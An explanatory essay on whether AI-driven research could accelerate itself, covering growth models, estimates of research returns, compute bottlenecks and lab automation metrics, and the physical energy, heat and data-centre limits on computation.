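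People often call this "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor without people, and adds that "We are not there yet." In a note from METR (2026), two researchers point out that some people apply the term to any feedback, and others only to feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. The two researchers avoid the term and ask whether progress would keep accelerating with no extra staff or chips.

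### The growth model

Most attempts to answer this start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ × Rᵝ¹ × A^(1−β₂).

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent β₁ is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and smaller if they duplicate each other's work. β₂ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

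Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If efficiency doubles, the laboratory can run twice as many copies of its AI researcher, so research input R is proportional to efficiency A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(β₁−β₂), which rises with A if β₁ is larger than β₂ and falls if β₁ is smaller. The ratio β₁/β₂ is called the returns to research, r, and is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once.

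Suppose β₁ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research, but the workforce has doubled, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. Each doubling is therefore faster than the last if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. If r is 1.5, the second doubling needs 1.59 times as much research and takes 0.79 times as long, or about 4.8 months. If r is 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long, or about 8.1 months.

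| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 months | 3.8 months | 26 months |

Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain. With r at 1.5, an endless series of doublings would take only 29 months, so the formula predicts infinite efficiency by then, which is impossible. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that the model puts no limit on how much research can go on at once. In the model, a big enough workforce would finish all the research in five minutes, but real experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

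Duplicated effort reduces the acceleration. If r is still 1.5 but β₁ is only 0.5, the second and third doublings take 5.3 and 4.8 months.

A large burst of progress is still possible when r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7, efficiency has been doubling every six months, and automation suddenly gives the laboratory ten times as much research effort. The next doubling takes about 18 days. Each later one takes longer because r is below 1, and after about 16 months the pace is back to one doubling every six months. By then efficiency has risen about 200-fold, far more than it would have without the automation.

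### Bostrom's recalcitrance and Benthall's objection

Bostrom put the same problem more loosely in *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. A system that works on itself adds to its own optimisation power as it gets smarter. If recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially.

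Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) takes up this formula and objects that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, as a system uses up the easy improvements and has to search longer for the rest. If both optimisation power and recalcitrance rise linearly with intelligence, their ratio approaches a constant, so intelligence grows by about the same amount each year instead of exploding.

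If "intelligence" means algorithmic efficiency and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, constant recalcitrance corresponds to r = 1 and Benthall's rising recalcitrance to r = 0.5. Acceleration requires falling recalcitrance, meaning that each added unit of efficiency takes less effort than the one before, even though each doubling takes more. Benthall's algebra therefore proves that an explosion isn't automatic, but it doesn't establish the value of r. Whether recalcitrance counts as constant or rising depends on the unit of intelligence, which neither he nor Bostrom specified.

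Benthall also had a more specific argument, about prediction. He took prediction to be part of any kind of intelligence, and modelled an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data by Bayes' rule. Such an agent can become a better predictor in four ways:

- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but no calculation is better than a perfect one.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
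- It could start from better prior beliefs. But a prior is by definition whatever the agent believes before it sees the data, so the agent has no intelligent way to choose a new one.
- It can get better data, which means interacting with the world outside.

He concluded that an AI can't improve very far by rewriting itself, and that people worried about AI should focus more on who controls data and hardware. He admitted this was "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

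The ceilings on accuracy and speed matter only to a system close to them, and Forethought's rough estimate leaves room for a trillionfold improvement in software. The point about priors is right for an ideal Bayesian agent. In practice, much of a language model's prior lies in its design, which researchers change by trying several designs and keeping the one that learns best. Replacing LSTMs with transformers gave language models something like a better prior. Benthall could fairly reply that those trials are a way of gathering data and that they need hardware. Economists now take roughly that objection most seriously.

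### Experiments need chips

In the growth model, more AI researchers always mean more research. But if the number of chips is fixed, a million new researchers have to share the same machines for their experiments. Economists describe such cases with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, research output is

F = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/ρ), where the exponent p stands for ρ.

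K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, human or AI. Both start at 1, so F also starts at 1. The parameter ρ describes how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, extra labour helps less and less, and F never rises above 2^(−1/ρ).

When ρ is −1, ten times the labour gives 1.8 times the output, and unlimited labour gives at most 2 times. When ρ is −0.2, ten times the labour gives 2.8 times the output, a thousand times gives about 10 times, and unlimited labour gives at most 32 times. Both cases count as a "compute bottleneck", but a laboratory that did 32 years' worth of research in one year would change the world, while one that did two years' worth would have a much smaller effect.

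Any such ceiling eventually stops the acceleration. Once research output levels off, the growth rate can keep rising only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because AI progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

How well labour can replace compute depends on how much clever researchers can do with few chips. They might choose better experiments, or use small training runs to predict the results of large ones. Skeptics reply that ideas for frontier models have to be tested near frontier scale. Some gains appear only at scale, which gives this view some support.

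Whitfill and Wu tried to use the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to measure how well research labour and compute substitute for each other. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If laboratories respond to such a change by shifting heavily towards compute, the two inputs are good substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures this. Labour can replace compute well enough for research to keep growing if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

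In the baseline specification, which uses the total compute available for research, σ was 2.58. At that value, a shortage of chips wouldn't stop a software explosion. The other specification uses the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its frontier models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

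So the same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions. They also have a serious gap, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute each laboratory used for research. They had only a press report that OpenAI spent about a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every laboratory in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although the second specification needs to measure that number. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong".

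### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published results. Eth and Davidson (2025) put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated 1.2 from computer vision data, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated 0.83 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill estimated 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

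Most of these ranges include 1, and the inputs behind them are doubtful. Ho and Whitfill got their estimate of 1.89 by measuring research effort as the number of published papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. Transformers, for instance, use shortcuts between layers that researchers first developed for recognising images.

They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computers. In natural logarithms, its compute spending grew by 1.3 a year, its staff by 0.85 and the efficiency of training by about 1.1. They estimated that compute accounts for two-thirds of the research input. If staff account for the other third,

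r = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This is so close to 1 that a small error in any of the inputs would put it on the other side.

Adding a compute bottleneck lowers all these figures. Ho and Whitfill considered the case ρ = 0, in which adding labour can raise research output without limit, but labour's effect is weighted by its one-third share of the input. Doubling the workforce without adding chips then raises output by 26 per cent. The loop accelerates only if one-third of r is above 1, and their estimate of 1.89 for r gives 0.63.

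They argued that more statistics of this kind wouldn't settle much, and that researchers should run experiments. They proposed assigning research teams compute budgets at random and seeing how much the teams with fewer chips discover. They also proposed measuring how much software progress comes from better data, because a large share would make a software explosion less likely. Patel and Han have since done a version of the second experiment with small models, and found that newer text helped more than newer training recipes.

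### More copies or better ones

The growth model treats a better AI as more copies of the old one, which has strange implications. Tadepalli observes that, under the model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly point out that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably change very little. The model ignores the old distinction between collective and quality superintelligence, so it is of little use for assessing a qualitative edge.

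Tadepalli splits research into many tasks and tracks two quantities. *Capability* is the share of the tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much of that work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, research ends up limited by how fast people can do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same compute over more tasks and has no more AI labour than before.

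Efficiency and capability each have their own r, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divided a growth rate of 0.92 a year by a growth rate in research staff of 0.86, both in natural logarithms, and got 1.07. For capability, he got 3.45. He also drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both values were above 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence.

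The capability figure involves more guesswork. Nobody has published a list of the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software, and assumes that the lengths of research tasks follow the same pattern as METR's 96 test tasks. Each doubling of the horizon would then automate 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. That seems optimistic, because test designers choose tasks with a clear beginning and a score at the end. Much research has neither, such as deciding which of two puzzling results deserves another month of work.

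Tadepalli's estimate of r for efficiency depends almost entirely on how fast algorithms improve, and published rates differ widely. If efficiency triples every year, r is about 1.3. If it grows tenfold every year, r is 2.7, and if it grows by a factor of 1.57, the rate Patel and Han measured in small models, r is 0.5. These rates describe training, while Tadepalli is mainly interested in the cost of running a model. None of the fifth of his draws with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

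The model also leaves out compute for experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges. If chips are as much of a bottleneck as in Whitfill and Wu's second specification, 49 per cent is too high.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, covers several possible bottlenecks, including experiments. The paper adds up two effects that a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency has on the discovery of further algorithms. The direct effect is usually to slow discovery, because ideas get harder to find. The indirect effect comes through better AI models, and equals how much the efficiency gain improves the models multiplied by how much better models speed up discovery. Progress keeps accelerating if the total is more than 1 per cent.

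Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, the researchers calculated that each one-unit rise in capability would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the loop to sustain itself. From laboratories' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimated the actual gain at about 9 per cent per unit since coding agents appeared. By this estimate the loop can't yet sustain itself, although the gain per unit has been growing. In the METR note, two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They had looked at the usual reasons an acceleration might fade and found none overwhelming.

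Even if the feedback loop is strong, an AI could become superb at shortening training runs without improving as much at medicine or military planning, which depend less on algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore model narrow and broad capabilities separately. A lead in narrow capabilities wouldn't by itself give anyone power over institutions.

### What laboratories have measured

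Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure the share of AI research that AI already does. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic's researchers sorted the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, under human supervision. The figure was below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and hasn't published the list of tasks, so nobody outside the company can check the ratings.

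The rise is steep, but having Claude do 26 per cent of the work may not speed research up much. Suppose every project needs all kinds of task in fixed proportions, and Claude does its share instantly and at no cost. The staff still have to do the other 74 per cent, so they finish projects at most 1.35 times as fast. If people can partly work around a slow task, to the extent Tadepalli assumes, the maximum is about 2.2 times. With fixed proportions, the maximum would be 10 times if Claude did 90 per cent of the work and 100 times if it did 99 per cent. Most of the possible speedup therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest.

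In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported the same month that a person still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs that much help can be very useful, but it does not run a research program on its own.

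In the most informative outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both resulting studies. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they fit a worry that Cunningham and colleagues mention, that AI may handle the work of research while lacking the "taste" to judge what is worth doing. A laboratory with that weakness would use its chips to run mediocre experiments, however much engineering it could do.

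Rising benchmark scores don't show whether the loop sustains itself. In Burtsev's model, more money, staff and chips speed everything up, including how fast researchers use up good ideas, so capability can rise quickly with no self-amplification. Conversely, a loop that has just become self-amplifying looks at first like ordinary progress.

Burtsev's test uses a "reproduction number," which divides the amount an improvement adds to further research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, improvements build on each other. Commenters in Benthall's old discussion thread had a similar test, asking how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. To estimate the reproduction number, a laboratory would have to compare successive generations of models and record how much each contributed to the next. METR has asked the companies for similar data,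 including the share of technical advances that AI produced.

### Who is improving itself?

At present, the system that refines its own training is the laboratory. Claude doesn't decide to train its successor, buy the chips or approve the release. Burtsev treats self-improvement as a property of the whole system of models, researchers, computers and procedures, which can continue to include people. A laboratory that checks and adopts AI-written changes efficiently may improve itself more effectively than an AI that works alone and produces changes that fail in testing. Benthall made a similar argument about organisations in 2012, and on this point he has turned out to be largely right.

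The laboratory may not keep control of the process, because every human step takes time. In Burtsev's model, an extra improvement can grow in each development cycle by no more than a factor equal to the reproduction number, however many researchers work on it. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the limit is 2.25-fold a year. If the laboratory shortens the cycle to three months by dropping human reviews, the limit rises to about fivefold, without better ideas or more chips. Checking each new model therefore slows development, which gives a laboratory in a race a reason to drop the checks.

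The self-improving system can also be larger than one laboratory. Researchers change jobs, read each other's papers and use the same software, so an improvement made in one place speeds up work in others. If each improvement at either of two laboratories led to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, the two together would have a reproduction number of 1.1 and could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. If one stopped sharing its results and lost access to the other's, its number would fall to 0.7 and its progress would begin to slow.

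## How power and heat limit computation

Better software can do more with a fixed number of chips, but every chip still turns almost all of its electricity into heat. The owner has to buy the power and remove the heat, even if a superintelligence wrote the software. Physics sets a minimum energy for most computation, though present hardware uses far more than that.

### The minimum energy of a computation

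The minimum comes from erasing information, as the physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961. A bit of memory can hold a 0 or a 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible states become one. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so the memory loses k ln 2 of entropy. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total entropy, and the surroundings must therefore gain at least as much. Releasing heat Q into surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, which gives

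Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

Forethought converts this bound into FLOP per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit number, so it loses about 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought estimates that present chips achieve about 10¹³, which leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

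At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a one-gigawatt site would need nearly four months at full power to complete a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, Forethought's old guess for GPT-6. At Landauer's limit, the same run would take about 930 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American household uses in a month.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit, kT ln 2, is proportional to temperature, so a computer at 3 K could in principle erase bits with a hundredth of the energy needed at 300 K. On Earth, the energy used for refrigeration cancels this saving. Even an ideal refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K to 300 K, which brings the total per bit back up to kT ln 2 at the outside temperature.

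### How close silicon can get

Nobody knows how to build a computer that works at Landauer's limit, and conventional chips can't reach it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient chips made with CMOS, the standard technology for silicon chips, could become. It collects typical figures for energy use, which are far above Landauer's limit.

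| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit FLOP | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 50 million |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 200 million |
| Reading a bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |

Moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory uses about 500 times as much energy as the operation that uses it, so chip designers try to use each number many times before fetching another.

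Part of the gap exists because reliable bits need more energy. The chance that thermal noise pushes a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT). At a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half, which makes the bit useless. A barrier of 40 kT lowers it to about 4 in 10¹⁸, but a large chip switches bits around 10¹⁹ times a second, so it would still make dozens of errors a second. Ho and colleagues therefore allowed between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, and between 30 and 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation.

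Charging a chip's wires takes energy proportional to their capacitance and to the square of the voltage, so cutting the voltage from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would reduce that energy by a factor of 49. Below 0.1 volts, circuits leak current and make errors. Shorter wires would also take less energy, but they need smaller transistors, and the capacitance of a given length of wire has barely changed in fifteen years.

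The central estimate for the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication needs about 16 times as much circuitry, so the limit at that precision is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for about a 200-fold improvement. The uncertainty is a factor of five in either direction, and that range covers only one standard deviation.

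Michael Frank, an engineer who has worked on low-energy computing since the 1990s, is more pessimistic. Frank and Edwards (2025), in *Industry perspective*, say that the industry's roadmaps "paint a dire picture of diminishing returns". In the 2022 roadmap, low-level energy efficiency only doubles by 2037. Frank works for a company that develops an alternative, so he has an interest in conventional chips reaching their limits, but the roadmap is the industry's. However, it projects what manufacturers expect to build, while Ho and colleagues asked what physics allows.

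Whole chips have improved much faster than that, partly because designers moved to less precise arithmetic and removed circuits that AI doesn't need. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the best AI chips have doubled in efficiency about every two years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain over the H100 would take 16 years, and reaching Landauer's limit from today's chips would take about 45.

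### What reversible computing would change

Landauer's bound applies only when a computer destroys information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to recover its inputs from its outputs, and it undoes intermediate steps instead of erasing their results. Adding two numbers is reversible if the machine keeps one of them. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, cites a proof that a reversible machine can run any computation with a modest increase in time and memory. It must still erase some information, because correcting an error maps several wrong states onto one right one, and because the machine can't undo the changes in the outside world that its sensors report.

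The practical saving comes from adiabatic computing, which changes voltages slowly so that a circuit can recover most of the charge it uses. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) states that the energy lost in each operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes. A chip at half speed uses half the energy per operation and does half as many operations a second, so its power falls to a quarter. Two such chips do the same work as the original chip at half the power.

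FirstPrinciples made the same calculation in an article that quotes Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire Computing, and noted that the customer has to buy more chips. At recent prices, the extra chips cost far more than the electricity they save. Ho and colleagues report that an H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. A second chip at the same price would cost $30,000 and save $1,500 of electricity. Slow chips make more sense if hardware becomes very cheap, or if a site can't get more power at any price.

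In August 2025, Vaire tested a reversible chip, Ice River, that used around 30 per cent less energy than an ordinary chip performing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Ordinary chips improve by about that much in a year. Reversible circuits also need extra wires and steps to keep and then undo their intermediate results. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a program for designing such circuits, concludes that they suit highly repetitive calculations on hardware that stays busy. Much of AI training is like this, so reversible chips may eventually matter for AI, but one that could replace an H100 is a long way off.

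### Does energy rule out superintelligence?

Some critics think a superintelligence would need more power than civilisation can supply. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, estimate its power demand as

P = P_brain × f × G × s.

The estimate uses 12 watts for P_brain, the power of a human brain, and 2.7 × 10¹³ for f, the number of times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. It uses 8 billion for G, the number of brains to match, and 3 for s, the margin of superiority, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Multiplying the four values gives 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 per cent of the sun's total output. Surpassing one person by the same margin would still take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

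The result depends heavily on the assumptions. *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, a preprint of the same paper, used 8 million brains, on the grounds that few people spend their time planning and coordinating human affairs. It gave a range of 10¹³ to 7.8 × 10²² watts. The comparison that matters for institutions is outmatching a firm of 100,000 people, for which G should be 100,000.

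But f does most of the work. Stiefel and Coggan took it from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in molecular detail. Simulating 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts, and one second of activity took more than eight hours. They scaled this up to a human brain, which gave 2.7 gigawatts, and then multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation ran so slowly. (There is also a slip in the arithmetic. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, and they used 9 × 10⁸. With numbers this large it hardly matters.)

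Landauer's bound implies that a simulation like this greatly overstates how much the brain computes. Simulating a whole human brain in the same detail at full speed would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP per second. If a brain did that much irreversible calculation on 12 watts, it would achieve almost 4 × 10²² FLOP per joule, a thousand times beyond the limit that Forethought derived. So most of those operations can't correspond to computation in the brain. They calculate the chemistry and electricity of neurons, just as simulating a pocket calculator atom by atom would take a supercomputer to add two numbers.

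Stiefel and Coggan anticipated part of this. They accept that a machine needn't copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do as much computation. They doubt that leaving out biological detail would reduce the computation by much more than a factor of 1,000, but give no measurement to support that figure.

Forethought estimates that a lifetime of human learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over 30 years. A brain that does this on 20 watts achieves 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, only about five times the figure for present chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second on 700 watts, so on this estimate the chips to match 100,000 brains would draw 70 megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest data centres use. If a brain's work takes a thousand times more computation, the chips would draw 70 gigawatts, far more than any company has. The estimate is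 too rough to exclude either figure, and matching the computation of 100,000 brains wouldn't guarantee matching their abilities.

Even rapid gains in efficiency would take decades to close a gap of 2.7 × 10¹³. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much work. If chips also become 40 per cent more efficient each year, the energy needed for a given piece of work falls by about 60 per cent a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 34 years. If Stiefel and Coggan were right about f, they would be right that superintelligence isn't close.

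People who argue that power and heat limit computation don't claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle, and the brain is good evidence that it isn't. The brain produces human intelligence on 20 watts, and nothing suggests that evolution found the best possible design. How much better a machine could be is disputed. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a forum post, defends the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. It answers a critic who argued that a synapse does much more than a simple switch and that wiring uses most of the energy.

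Hardware that stores data and learns in the same place, as the brain does, might save much of the energy that chips spend on moving data. *Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory* (2024) projects that such hardware could train a system with 10¹⁵ parameters on 10⁸ to 10⁹ joules. That is at most about 280 kilowatt-hours, and 6 to 7 orders of magnitude below the projection for present hardware. The result is theoretical, and nobody has built a machine that comes near this efficiency.

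### From the chip to the outside air

Heat is hard to manage in today's data centres because it is so concentrated. Engineers pack chips tightly because longer connections are slower and use more energy. If they halve the distances on a flat chip, they can fit four times as many switches into each square centimetre and run each one twice as fast. The heat per square centimetre then rises eightfold, unless each switching operation uses less energy. *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* argues that no cooling system can keep up with this increase in the long run.

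So far cooling has kept up, mainly by replacing air with liquid. In NVIDIA's Rubin systems of 2026, a metal block with coolant channels, called a cold plate, sits against each chip. The coolant enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at around 55 °C, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's latest trick for cooling its data center hardware is... hot water?*. A heat exchanger usually transfers the heat to a separate building water loop, and pumps send that water outdoors. There, either a dry cooler blows air across the pipes, like a car radiator, or a cooling tower evaporates some of the water.

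Using hot coolant saves a lot of energy. Heat flows by itself only from warmer things to cooler ones, so water at 45 °C loses heat to the air even on a 35 °C afternoon, while a loop at 20 °C needs a chiller, a large refrigerator. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says dry coolers can remove the heat for much of the year. The company, which has a product to sell, told Business Today (2026) that some climates would need chillers for only about 1 per cent of the year, and that cooling has historically taken up to 40 per cent of a data centre's electricity.

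Each rack also draws much more power than before. The engineering blogger manishklach gives a heat load of 7 megawatts for 50 racks of NVIDIA's previous generation, or 140 kilowatts each. The server maker Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 227 kilowatts for a Rubin rack of 72 GPUs. In that design, 16 racks take 3.6 megawatts of a 5-megawatt supply, which leaves 1.4 megawatts for everything else, such as networking, storage and cooling.

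Water that warms by ΔT carries away heat at a rate of

P = ṁ × c × ΔT,

where ṁ is the mass of water flowing per second and c is its heat capacity, 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree. With a 10-degree rise, one Rubin rack needs about 5.4 litres a second. A site that produces a gigawatt of heat needs 24 cubic metres a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. The water circulates, so the site doesn't consume it. If the site instead got rid of all the heat by evaporation, it would lose about 36,000 tonnes of water a day. Dry coolers avoid the loss but have to move some 85,000 cubic metres of air a second, if the air also warms by 10 degrees.

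These cooling requirements are large, but engineers can meet them by building more of the same equipment. Power-usage effectiveness (PUE), the usual measure of the overhead, is the total power of a site divided by the power of its computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. A site that cut its PUE from 1.4 to a perfect 1 could run 40 per cent more hardware on the same supply. That gain can happen only once, and the power of the largest site grows by that much in about five months.

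### Cooling in orbit

Some companies propose to put data centres in orbit, where solar panels can get almost continuous sunlight and nobody has to wait for a grid connection. The difficulty is that there is no air or water to carry heat away, so the site must radiate it. A surface of area A, temperature T and emissivity ε (how well it radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1) gives off

P = εσAT⁴,

where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per K⁴. At 300 K and an emissivity of 0.9, a flat radiator sheds 413 watts per square metre from each side. Getting rid of a gigawatt takes 1.2 square kilometres of two-sided radiator, ignoring the sunlight it absorbs. If the radiator runs at 330 K, close to the temperature of Rubin's outgoing coolant, 0.83 square kilometres is enough. The solar panels would be larger still, at about 3 square kilometres if they convert a quarter of the sunlight.

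Cooling an orbital data centre adds a lot of structure for rockets to lift, though heat doesn't make one impossible. If the radiator and its coolant weighed 5 kilograms per square metre, which is only a guess, 1.2 square kilometres of radiator would weigh 6,000 tonnes. An orbital site also needs the same chips as one on the ground.

Sandberg used the same law to study much larger computers. The heat a solid ball produces grows with its volume, while the surface that radiates it grows more slowly, so a big enough ball overheats. If a Rubin rack has a volume of two cubic metres, a ball with the same power density that radiated only from its surface would reach 1,000 K at a radius of 1.5 metres. Large machines therefore have to spread out or pipe their heat to big radiators, and spreading out slows communication between their parts.

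### The largest sites and what holds them back

In September 2026 the largest data centre that Epoch AI tracked was Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts of computing hardware. By November a site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and sometimes counts the cooling equipment outside. It expects 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

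Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. Computing capacity per unit of power has therefore grown 1.43-fold a year, which agrees with a separate estimate that chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year. So most of the growth in computing capacity comes from using more power.

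Growth in the largest sites may soon slow. The biggest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every 10 months, it would be about 3,600 megawatts by then. However, a bigger site could still open in 2028, because Epoch AI counts a planned site only after construction starts, and its *AI data centers* notes that the largest ones go from empty land to operation in under two years.

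Chips seem to have been the tighter constraint on the industry as a whole in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks as high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Factories had more capacity for making the processors. Even so, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

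Waiting for a grid connection can delay an individual site for years, but developers can afford expensive alternatives. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's Stargate programme had about 7 gigawatts planned at an estimated cost of more than $400 billion, or about $57 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt of electricity used all year costs about $0.9 billion at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $4.4 billion over five years. Doubling the price of power would raise the total five-year cost by only about 7 per cent, so a developer in a hurry can pay for gas turbines on the site. It can also split the demand among several sites, if the training run can work across the distance between them.

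Money can't overcome the shortage of power indefinitely. If the record for power use at a single site kept doubling every 10 months, in eight and a half years one site would need all of the United States' present generating capacity. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, and that this share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise total energy supply about 3,000-fold beyond that, and collectors around the sun could raise it by another factor of a billion. These two solar figures are physical limits and don't account for construction time.

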